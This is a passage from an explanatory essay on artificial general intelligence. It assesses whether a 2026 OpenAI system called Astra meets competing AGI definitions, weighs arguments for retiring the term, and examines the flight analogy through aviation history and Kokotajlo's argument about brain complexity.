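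Much of the evidence is missing. The comparison relies on results from earlier GPT models for both the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which a machine passes if it creates something that its designers cannot explain by its design. Many of the other proposed abilities had not been tested directly on Astra. Strong results in mathematics or computer use do not fill these gaps, because a machine's good performance in one field is weaker evidence of its ability in another than a person's would be.

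The AGI Society also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Days after the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, since Astra contributed only to the formalisation and checking.

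One of the listed tests comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They chose ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system could fail any two tasks and still pass, but excelling in a single field would not be enough.

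In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the market-research firm Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Huang with the bet, and Forrester thinks several of the bet's tasks are closer to superintelligence. The bet dates from the end of 2024, before that definition appeared, so Marcus did not invent a harder test in response to Astra. But Forrester is right about these tasks' difficulty. Most people could never make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so failing that task would not show that a system lacks ordinary human intelligence.

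The verdicts below apply the main definitions and tests to Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: almost any task expressible in language | Met | None |
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth by the human standard | Met, if behaviour is sufficient evidence | An agreed minimum for depth |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in all computable environments | No verdict, because the definition sets no AGI threshold | Results from a large random sample of environments |
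| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Shown for small games only | Learning efficiency in open-ended work, allowing for prior training |
| Wang: adaptation with limited knowledge and resources | No verdict, because the definition sets no AGI threshold | Tests of real-time adaptation to tasks its designers did not anticipate |
| Bennett: an artificial scientist | Not shown | Research in which Astra chooses the questions and experiments, with its data and energy use |
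| Legg: "minimal AGI" | Plausible | A search lasting months for ordinary tasks that it fails |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Plausible | Comparison with skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | Not shown | A score in every domain, especially long-term memory storage |
| Hassabis: every human cognitive ability | Very unlikely | Original work at the level of Einstein or Mozart, among much else |
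| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not shown | Comparison with workers across most paid jobs, with little supervision |
| Amodei: "powerful AI" | Not shown | Nobel-level ability in most relevant fields and reliable solo work lasting weeks |
| Huang's podcast test | Not shown | A billion-dollar app that Astra created itself |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight tasks out of ten | Not shown | Judged attempts at all ten |

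Astra clearly meets only two of the definitions, and the proponents of both had already applied them to earlier models. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would date AGI to 2023 or before, and Chen and colleagues had declared its arrival seven months before Astra's release. Nobody has yet shown that Astra was the first system to meet any of the other definitions. Brockman's "AGI era" may be a fair description of the period, but the evidence doesn't support dating AGI's arrival to September 2026.

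Single failures cannot settle the matter either. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such a failure would rule out AGI under Hassabis's definition, but not under one that requires success at most tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that machines are likely to combine superhuman ability with errors few people would make, because general intelligence is not a single capacity. On that view, silly mistakes and brilliant proofs are both poor evidence of whether a system has general intelligence.

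Early experience of using Astra is also hard to interpret. Goertzel told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This does not establish that Astra can do everything he can. Showing that would require testing it across his whole job, including the parts he hasn't thought of giving to a machine.

A long trial would be especially useful for testing memory. Brockman thinks it makes little difference whether a system stores what it learns in its parameters or in a written scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues regard workarounds like the scratchpad as brittle. Evaluators could test who is right by giving Astra a bookkeeping job for several months, correcting each kind of mistake once, and counting how often Astra repeated it.

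## Whether the term should be kept

Because one system can count as AGI under some definitions and not under others, several researchers want to retire the term. They complain that it is vague, that it carries value judgements which evidence cannot settle, that it is incoherent, and that it does harm. Critics often treat these complaints as one, but a word can be vague without being harmful, or the reverse. A more precise definition would therefore answer only some of the complaints.

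### Vagueness

A word is vague if it has borderline cases that more information would not settle. A man of 150 centimetres is not tall and a man of 200 centimetres is, but no exact height separates the two. Someone who knows that a man is exactly 181 centimetres can still be unsure whether to call him tall. This rarely causes trouble, because little depends on the borderline cases. When a decision depends on them, people pick a number, such as the minimum height for a fairground ride.

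Place names with unclear borders work in a similar way. Someone driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, doesn't need to know where it begins until they get close. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes the same point about AGI with the example of a holiday in New York. The travellers easily agree to buy plane tickets, and only later argue about whether they meant the state or the city, and which Broadway show to see.

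That essay also infers from all the arguing that AGI must be close, which doesn't follow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* mentions a survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades ago, when no machine was near AGI by any current standard.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, better explains why the borders matter now. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which the best systems have now entered. Machines' abilities are so uneven that they may meet some definitions of AGI years before others. If they had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they might have met every definition at about the same time.

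"AGI" is harder to make precise than "tall". People who disagree about where tallness begins still agree on which of two men is taller. But if one system reasons very well and forgets everything overnight, while another has a good memory and reasons less well, people can disagree about which is closer to AGI. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that generality and capability are both continuous, so any starting point for AGI is arbitrary, though the human level is a natural place to draw the line. Drawing it there helps only if people also agree on which humans and which tasks to use.

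Standards for AGI can also shift as systems improve. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He now points out that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. He may have raised his standard, or he may have realised what he cared about only when he saw a system that lacked it.

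### Value judgements

Two people can know everything about a country and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one gives most weight to elections and the other to the protection of minorities. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1955) that the proper use of some concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He thought these disputes were genuine, and that although no argument could end them, each side could support its position with respectable arguments and evidence.

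A concept needs more than heated dispute to count as essentially contested. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) summarises Gallie's criteria. The concept must matter to people, stay open to revision, and be complex enough for reasonable people to weight its parts differently. The disputants must know that they disagree, and must share an original example that each claims to represent faithfully.

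*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds most of these features in "general intelligence". It is a term of approval, it has many components, and its users know that others reject their definitions. Chollet, for example, gives most weight to efficient learning, while the definition in OpenAI's charter covers only paid work. The paper therefore predicts that more evidence of what machines can do will not by itself end the dispute. The reaction to Astra fits this prediction, since people drew opposite conclusions from the same scores.

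The paper leaves open whether the disputants share an original example. Most of them treat human beings as the clear case of general intelligence, which suggests the concept comes close to meeting Gallie's condition. But Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's best-known AI researcher, denies that humans have general intelligence.

Even if Gallie's account fits, not every question about AGI has to be a matter of values. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) compare intelligence with health because both words carry assumptions about what is desirable. A patient's blood pressure is a matter of fact even when people disagree about what good health involves. Similarly, choosing to define AGI by paid work involves a value judgement, but an evaluator can find out whether a system keeps accounts better than bookkeepers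 do.

Disagreement over what a word means is not a reason to abandon it. People dispute the meaning of "democracy", but hardly anyone proposes to stop using the word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that disagreement about privacy is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Disagreement over AGI does, however, rule out waiting for one definition to replace the rest.

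### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun makes the stronger complaint that general intelligence doesn't exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human brains evolved for a narrow range of problems, and that people seem general to themselves because they don't notice the problems they cannot represent. His example is chess, at which "we suck" because people lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

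*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) develops this argument. It relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. The theorem's version for learning shows that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when the results are averaged over every possible problem, weighted equally.

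For example, a learner might have to predict whether a lamp that has been on for ten nights will be on for the eleventh. Only two of the possible eleven-night histories begin with those ten nights, one ending with the lamp on and the other with it off. If the two are equally likely, predicting "on" is no better than predicting "off". The same is true whatever happened on the first ten nights, so no method of prediction can do better than 50% on average.

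Most of the histories in the average have no pattern. A lamp has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible histories over twenty nights. Only 1,023 computer programs are shorter than ten bits, so programs that short can generate fewer than 0.1% of the histories. But the real world is full of patterns. Lamps that were on for ten nights usually come on again, and a method that expects such patterns does better on the problems that actually arise, though it does worse on others that hardly ever occur.

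The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumptions about the world, and that no set of assumptions suits every conceivable world. Researchers still have to build and test systems to find out how wide a range of real problems one system can handle, because the theorem doesn't show this.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions that cover every computable task, and reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so their measure is not the equally weighted average that the theorem describes. It also has no pass mark, so it doesn't require strong performance in every environment.

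Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This argument would be decisive if a system had to learn every task separately, but someone who learns arithmetic has also learned part of bookkeeping, carpentry and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, though they point out that unrelated ones can interfere. Their best evidence for specialisation is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its designers built it for that job. Its success is a good reason to build specialised systems for some jobs, but it doesn't make the idea of a broadly capable system incoherent.

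### LeCun and Hassabis on being general

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program given enough time and memory. With enough time, memory and data, he said, such a system can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite.

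Neither standard is much use for classifying machines. If "general" means able to solve every possible problem, nothing is general, and the word can't distinguish a person from Deep Blue. If it means able to compute anything in principle, an old laptop with unlimited extra memory is general too. The laptop could run a program for translating Finnish, but that doesn't mean it could learn Finnish. "General" normally means broad rather than unlimited. A general store, for example, doesn't have to stock everything. Goertzel had used the word in this comparative sense from the beginning.

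LeCun's chess example concerns performance, not generality, since a person who loses to a chess program is still far more general than the program. Hassabis's reply is more relevant. He finds it remarkable that people invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

According to Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, LeCun later explained that he objected to using "general" to mean "human level". This narrower objection is fair, because a machine could be much broader than any person and still fail at some tasks, or it could match people in everything and still fail at a huge range of problems that no person can solve.

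### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. It doesn't have to be good at all of these tasks at once. They measure progress towards SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills. The main difference from Chollet's definition is that SAI does not use people as the benchmark. They think this goal favours models that learn to predict how the world behaves over ones that predict the next token.

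Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, but SAI is hard to assess. It doesn't specify how quickly a system must learn, so evaluators could compare two systems but not decide whether either was SAI. They would also have to choose which tasks to test. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined "utility", which determines which tasks beyond human ability count. Unlike Chollet's formula, the SAI metric doesn't correct for prior knowledge, so a system that had practised similar tasks could appear to learn quickly.

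The range of human tasks is also unclear. The paper's abstract requires SAI to surpass people at anything important they can do, whereas the formal definition covers "any task". Under the formal definition, SAI would have to be able to learn everything people can do and more. The term leaves out the word "general", but this definition requires at least as much breadth as most definitions of AGI.

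In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) keeps the term but argues that nobody can meaningfully call a system AGI without specifying the possible tasks, how often each one arises, the measure of performance, and the limits on resources such as computation and time. To prove that the frequency of tasks matters, he considers a system that does one task well and another badly. The system can qualify as AGI if only the first task ever arises, but not if only the second does.

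The proof is valid for his central point but uses extreme cases, since nobody would call a world with only one task a test of generality. The invented economy in which one system did all the digital work is more realistic. Whether that system did most of the economy's work depended on which jobs an evaluator counted.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as AGI. His proof supports this only for changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 2%, moving up to 3% of the weight to tasks it cannot do will not disqualify it for lack of breadth. A small change is enough only when a system is already close to the limit.

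### Harm

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object more to the term's political effects than to its logic. They call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that this promise helps executives avoid accountability for the money they collect. For example, they cite Eric Schmidt's suggestion that people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also say such promises helped motivate Stargate, a huge data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

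Schmidt's argument shows the harm clearly. The emissions can be measured now, while the benefit has no deadline and depends on a machine he has not specified, so nobody could show that the promise had failed. But Hanna and Bender also cite the governor of California, who was talking about "AI", not AGI, when he hoped the technology could help with traffic and homelessness. Politicians and executives can make the same promises without the term AGI, and Zuckerberg already prefers "personal superintelligence".

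Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are mainly concerned about research. They argue that a shared word makes researchers believe they share a goal, and that a vague goal lets them interpret almost any result as progress. A vague goal also lets developers postpone decisions about what a system is for. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which customers will use it, but they can't do this for a system that is supposed to work anywhere. The people affected by these systems and experts in other fields have little say in setting the goals.

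Their evidence that these problems exist is better than their evidence that the term AGI makes them worse. One of their examples, image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, is a failure of narrow AI. Their doubts about ARC-AGI are better supported. They suspected that the test, which was designed to encourage new ideas, would mostly encourage developers to chase high scores, and ARC Prize now believes that developers' training has undermined the test's first two versions.

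One reply is to define AGI more carefully, as Morris and colleagues tried to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that this attempt avoided a false appearance of agreement, and that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the other problems too. They still reject AGI as a goal because they want researchers to pursue many specific goals and think the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully they are defined. If the field must have a single goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is admirable but vaguer than any definition of AGI, and it gives engineers even less idea of what to build.

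A common name is also useful, even without an exact threshold for what counts as AGI. It helped the researchers around Goertzel find one another when most others worked on narrow programs. It still distinguishes a company that wants to automate most human work from one that sells an image generator, and a regulator might reasonably treat the two differently.

### A sharper definition, several or none

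How much precision a definition needs depends on its purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that people who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness, while forecasters need something they can measure over time. A definition used to trigger safety precautions should trigger them early, even if that means some false alarms. One used for a public ruling on whether AGI has arrived needs a test that independent evaluators can apply.

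A vague term therefore needs a sharper definition only when something depends on where its boundary lies. Two companies that want to tie payments to AGI need an exact test for it, or they can drop the term, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they switched to calendar dates.

People who disagree about what matters need several definitions, each with its own name, rather than a sharper version of one. Someone could then report that a system meets Legg's minimal standard but not the charter's. This would mostly answer the charge that the term is incoherent, provided that each definition also specifies its range of tasks and its limits on resources.

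For some purposes it is better to avoid the term AGI. Toner suggests naming the particular development that would change the world, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. According to a discussion of her essay, also titled *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project have already switched to more specific terms in their modelling. Safety plans can likewise use thresholds for particular dangerous abilities.

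These alternatives are still imprecise. "As adaptable as people", for instance, does not specify which people or which tasks. But someone who expects automated AI research and someone who expects mass unemployment would at least know that they were making different predictions.

Replacing the term "AGI" would not resolve the complaint about harm, because an undefined promise about "superintelligence" can be used to excuse present harms just as well. A government that took the complaint seriously would ask anyone seeking public money for AGI what the system will do, by when, and what result would count as failure.

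## The flight analogy: why a machine need not work like a brain

A machine that met one of these definitions might work very differently from a brain. Researchers have defended this possibility for more than sixty years by comparing intelligence with flight. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, although many early inventors assumed that a flying machine would have to flap because birds did. The argument has four steps.

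1. Birds fly by flapping their wings.
2. Aeroplanes fly without flapping theirs.
3. So flapping is not necessary for flight.
4. Likewise, brain-like workings may not be necessary for intelligence.

Aeroplanes prove that flight does not require flapping, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. The analogy supports only the weaker conclusion that general intelligence may not require a machine to work like a brain, since there is no agreed example of a machine with general intelligence. Still, even if the only general intelligence we know of runs on a brain, it does not follow that general intelligence requires something like a brain. The same reasoning applied to birds would wrongly imply that flight requires flapping.

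The argument doesn't show that any particular machine design is sufficient, since plenty of things that don't flap don't fly either. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, built a fixed-wing aeroplane with a 52-horsepower engine, and it fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. Nine days after the second failure, the Wright brothers flew with an engine of about 12 horsepower. In the same way, the fact that language models differ from brains is no evidence that they will become AGI. (Critics of scaling use the history of flight to argue that they won't, which is a separate argument.)

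### How the comparison developed

Paul Armer, who headed computing at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared intelligent machines to flying machines in his paper *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*. Ptak (2011) reproduces a bibliography that dates it to 30 September 1960. Armer conceded that people had wasted a lot of effort on machines that flapped their wings. But natural laws keep a bird in the air, and inventors succeeded once they began to understand the law of lift, even imperfectly. He thought natural laws governed thinking too, and saw no reason why engineers couldn't reproduce the brain's powers of association once they understood them. In Armer's version of the analogy, progress depends on understanding, and the resulting machine could work quite like a brain.

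Edsger Dijkstra's remark about submarines often appears beside the flight analogy, but he was making a different point. In *The threats to computing science* (1984), a talk to a computing conference in Austin, Texas, he criticised Alan Turing for looking for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question he thought "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine travels at the same speed and depth whether or not "swim" is the right verb. The remark is about vocabulary and gives no argument that a machine could match a mind. Dijkstra is also an odd person to cite in support of predictions of AGI, since he spent much of the talk attacking inflated expectations of computers. His comparison works best when everyone agrees on what the machine does, but people who argue over whether a language model is AGI often disagree about that too, for example about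 whether it could hold down a job for months.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford used flight to argue against the Turing test in their 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. An equivalent test for flight would require a machine to fly so much like a bird that an observer couldn't tell the two apart. Aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish out of the ocean. "No aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight," they concluded, and engineers using that test would have had to count the aeroplane as a failure. A program might have to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass the Turing test, and they compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

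They called this part of the paper "On Computational Wings" and reused the title for a 1998 article in a special issue of *Scientific American*. The best-known version of the joke is in the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who observe that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons.

Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive Orthoses*, say early inventors pursued "artificial birds" instead of artificial flight, and think AI research made the same mistake when it set out to imitate people. They would rather build machines that extend human abilities, as spectacles do, although spectacles would never pass a Turing test for being an eye. They also compare public reactions to the two technologies. Eminent scientists argued that flight was impossible while the Wrights were already demonstrating it, and by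 the 1920s writers were calling for a ban because it was too dangerous. Critics of AI, they say, moved just as quickly from "you can't do it" to "you shouldn't do it". But critics who are wrong about whether something is possible can still be right about its dangers, and aircraft did turn out to be extremely destructive in war.

Hayes and Ford are right about the Turing test, because a machine can fail it by being too good at something. They also make the bolder claim that trying to imitate nature holds a field back. Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines* reports Ford's view that it may be too hard to discover the principles of intelligence by modelling computers on human thought, just as it was too hard to discover aerodynamics by modelling aircraft on bird wings. It describes this view as controversial within AI. The bolder claim depends on how inventors actually learned to fly.

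### How much the inventors took from birds

Hayes and Ford think it was sensible to build flapping machines when nobody knew how birds flew, because copying as much as possible was a way to find out which features mattered. But they hold that flight advanced rapidly only after inventors stopped imitating birds and worked on well-defined problems such as lift and stability. They also say that nobody could have got the idea of the airfoil, the cross-section that gives a wing its lift, from birds, because a bird's wing is too complicated and flexible to suggest it.

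The biggest departure from birds came a century before the Wrights. A bird's flapping wings hold it up and also drive it forward. In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley engraved a small silver disc with a design for an aircraft that separated these functions, using a fixed wing for lift and paddles for propulsion. With this separation, an inventor could study wings without an engine and improve the propulsion without redesigning the wings.

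Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, mounted test surfaces on a rotating arm, measured the force of the air on them at different angles, and found that slightly curved surfaces gave much more lift than flat ones. He published the results in 1889 in a book whose title means *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*, which also contains detailed studies of storks. He then made around two thousand glides between 1891 and 1896, when he died in a crash. Hayes and Ford date his gliders to 1880, about a decade too early. Lilienthal studied curved surfaces because birds' wings are curved, so his book is strong evidence against Hayes and Ford's account of the airfoil.

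The Wright brothers used Lilienthal's figures to design their early gliders, but their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested as many as two hundred model wings in it. They traced part of the shortfall to a traditional constant for air pressure, which was about 50% too high, and part to the differences between their wings and Lilienthal's. They also learned that long, narrow wings worked better than short, wide ones. Their 1902 glider used these results and flew well.

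Engineers now write the relationship that the brothers were measuring as

L = ½ρv²SC

- L is the lift, the force that holds the aircraft up, in newtons.
- ρ is the density of the air, in kilograms per cubic metre.
- v is the speed of the wing through the air, in metres per second.
- S is the area of the wing, in square metres.
- C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the oncoming air. Wind tunnels are one way to find it.

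The Wrights' 1903 powered aeroplane, the Flyer, had about 47 square metres of wing and weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, so it needed about 3,340 newtons of lift. With an air density of 1.2, an airspeed of 15 metres per second and a lift coefficient of 0.53, the lift equation gives ½ × 1.2 × 15² × 47 × 0.53, or about 3,360 newtons, which is just enough. At half the speed, the same wing at the same angle would produce only a quarter of that lift, and the Flyer would stay on the ground. The engine mattered because it provided the thrust needed to maintain speed against air resistance.

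The equation contains no term for feathers, muscle or flapping, and it applies to a gliding gull as well as to the Flyer. Hayes and Ford rely on this when they say that aerodynamics applies equally to metal and feathered wings. Ford (2019) similarly claims that the laws of thought apply to any reasoner, whatever it is made of. Such laws may exist, but nobody has an equation that predicts a machine's general intelligence from measurable features of its design. Hayes and Ford suggest that computer science has the same role as aerodynamics. Computer scientists can prove what a program could compute in principle, but they can't yet predict which programs will learn to run a shop.

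The Flyer resembled birds in some ways and differed from them in others.

| Feature | Bird | Wright Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Wing cross-section | curved | curved |
| Keeping level from side to side | twists its wings, among other movements | pilot twists the wings with cables |
| Thrust | flapping wings | two propellers and a petrol engine |
| Control surfaces besides the wings | a tail that fans and tilts, with no upright fin | a horizontal elevator in front and an upright rudder behind |
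| Wing covering | feathers | cotton cloth |

A resemblance between the Wrights' designs and birds doesn't prove that the brothers copied birds. In a letter of May 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote that watching buzzards had led him to believe they recovered their balance by twisting their wing tips. But Orville Wright recalled in 1941 that although the brothers had watched birds closely, he could not think of anything they had first learned that way. He compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, because the important movements are easy to see only once you know what to look for. Wilbur's letter is probably better evidence, because he wrote it while they were designing their first full-sized glider. Still, he might have thought of twisting the wings before he noticed buzzards doing it.

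The history therefore supports the claim that imitation is unnecessary, but not the claim that flight succeeded because inventors stopped imitating birds. Inventors abandoned flapping, kept the curved wing, and used measurements to decide which of their other ideas to keep.

AI has also borrowed selectively from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed an artificial neuron, a drastically simplified nerve cell, and today's neural networks descend from it. But developers train these networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error, and brains probably don't learn in quite this way. The attention operation in a transformer has no well-established counterpart in the brain either. In 1995 Hayes and Ford called expert systems, which apply rules written by people, "hugely successful". Neural networks, which are loosely based on the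 brain, have since overtaken expert systems at many tasks, including translation. This is some evidence against the view that borrowing from biology misdirects AI.

### Kokotajlo on the brain's complexity

People who expect AGI to take a long time often point out that brains are extraordinarily complicated, that nobody fully understands them, and that they learn from far less data than machines do. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that such facts by themselves are "almost zero evidence" that powerful AI is hard to build. He was writing about transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Human-level AGI would count, but so might a very good set of research tools.

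He asks readers to suppose that transformative AI is easy to build and takes only a simple network ten times the size of a human brain and ten times as much training. He argues that evolution would still have produced the complicated human brain.

- A brain ten times larger would use ten times as much energy, make its owner less mobile and be very hard to give birth to. Evolution would favour intricate tricks that achieved the same abilities in a smaller space.
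- A childhood ten times longer would give predators and accidents far more chances to kill the child, so instincts would often be better than learning.
- Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds small improvements at little extra cost.
- An animal with a powerful but blank brain might be very capable and have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may be there to direct its owner's behaviour, and not to make the owner cleverer.

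The argument is about probability, and the odds form of Bayes' theorem makes it exact:

odds after = odds before × P(complex brain if AI is easy) / P(complex brain if AI is hard)

The odds here are the odds that AI is easy to build, and P is the probability of finding that brains are complex, given that AI is easy or given that it is hard. Suppose someone starts with even odds, is certain that brains would be complex if AI were hard, and accepts Kokotajlo's reasons for thinking they would be 95% likely to be complex if AI were easy. The odds fall from 1 to 0.95, so the probability that AI is easy drops from 50% to about 49%. If the person thought complexity only 50% likely in the easy case, the probability would drop to 33%. Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting complexity either way are good, so a figure much closer to 95% than to 50% seems right.

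In the late nineteenth century, few people understood how a buzzard could soar for miles without flapping, because few realised that air rises as well as moving sideways. Birds were also far more energy-efficient than the first aeroplanes and could take off from rough ground. A sceptic in 1895 would still have been wrong to conclude from all this that flying machines were a long way off.

Kokotajlo also uses flight to support a claim about timing. In his comparison, an engine's power-to-weight ratio corresponds to a network's size and training time in AI. He guessed that aeroplanes had appeared soon after engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, then confirmed that the Wrights' engine was close to this level. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other historical engines and found a rising trend that reached the level of bird muscle at about the time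 of the first flights. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. The corresponding milestone for AI would be enough computation to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. On his view, working out the details should then take only a few years.

Kokotajlo says computation can replace insight in two ways. Researchers can use it to search automatically for better designs and to build larger systems, for which a cruder design may be good enough. He claims that this makes a working design easier to find, but not that enlarging a bad design makes it work. He notes that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would still have failed with an engine a hundred times more powerful.

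Kokotajlo deserves some credit for making his guess before he saw the data, but he acknowledges that the data are incomplete. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, and many of the figures for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. Langley's engine was about four times as powerful as the Wrights' and weighed roughly the same, yet his aeroplane failed. This fits Kokotajlo's distinction between who invented the aeroplane and when, but it also shows that a good engine was not enough. The Wrights had worked out how to control an aircraft by 1902, using gliders without engines. If nobody had done that work, engines could have produced more power for their weight than bird muscle without anyone flying for long.

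To show how little insight is needed to fly with a very powerful engine, Kokotajlo imagined a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity, a helicopter-style rotor on each tip and a small propeller for steering. A reader pointed out that the low centre of gravity would not keep it upright, a common mistake known as the pendulum rocket fallacy. A pendulum swings back to the vertical because it hangs from a fixed pivot, but a craft in the air has no pivot. When it tilts, the thrust from its rotors tilts with it, so nothing turns it upright. Kokotajlo added a correction to the essay, and later wrote that he had accidentally picked an example that contradicted his point, though he still thought the point sound. One bad example doesn't refute his argument, but it does suggest that a powerful engine does little to make up for a poor understanding of control.

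### What a better argument for delay would need

Kokotajlo says that anyone who cites a feature of the brain as a reason to expect slow progress has to show both that AI needs that feature and that researchers won't work out how to reproduce it soon after they have enough computation. He doesn't claim that every argument for slow progress fails.

He tries this with data efficiency. The poor version of the argument is that AI must be far off because people learn from much less data than machines. The better version starts from work that would transform the world, such as running a company or designing new chips. These jobs offer few chances to practise, so a slow learner would make many expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it acquired them. In this version, larger networks do learn from less data, but the improvement is too gradual to reach the human level soon.

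Kokotajlo called this a good argument but wasn't persuaded by it, partly because he hadn't checked its claims. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need a bird's energy efficiency, or that flight control would take decades to solve. Aeroplanes didn't need that efficiency, and control took less time to solve. Data efficiency may also be proving less of an obstacle than expected in some areas. Astra's efficient play on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests this, although it had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

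Whether AGI needs data efficiency depends partly on the definition. Under ARC Prize's definition, an inefficient learner can't be AGI, whatever else it can do. Under OpenAI's charter, data efficiency matters only if most paid work requires it. The flight analogy is a good reply to someone who says that AGI needs a particular mechanism, such as neurons that fire in pulses, because flapping was a means of flying and aeroplanes could do without it. The analogy doesn't work against someone who has made an ability part of the definition, because a machine then needs that ability to be AGI, just as an aeroplane needs to stay in the air to fly.

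Flight may also be an unusually favourable case. Physicists have long known that fusion powers the stars and that the key variables are temperature, density and how long the hot fuel stays confined, but after decades of work nobody runs a commercial fusion power station. Someone who reasoned from fusion would expect a long delay between knowing the key variables and having a useful machine.

Animals also evolved powered flight at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence has appeared only once as far as anyone knows. This suggests that flight may be the easier problem. One could reply that some components of intelligence, such as quick learning, are more widespread than the whole. Dolphins, for instance, can learn new games from trainers in minutes. But many animals may have inherited quick learning from a common ancestor, in which case it evolved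 only once among them.

Kokotajlo described flight as only weak evidence for his view of timing, and wanted someone to study other attempts to build machines with an obvious biological counterpart. That would be a much better test. Flight is a famous example because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed.

### Recognising success

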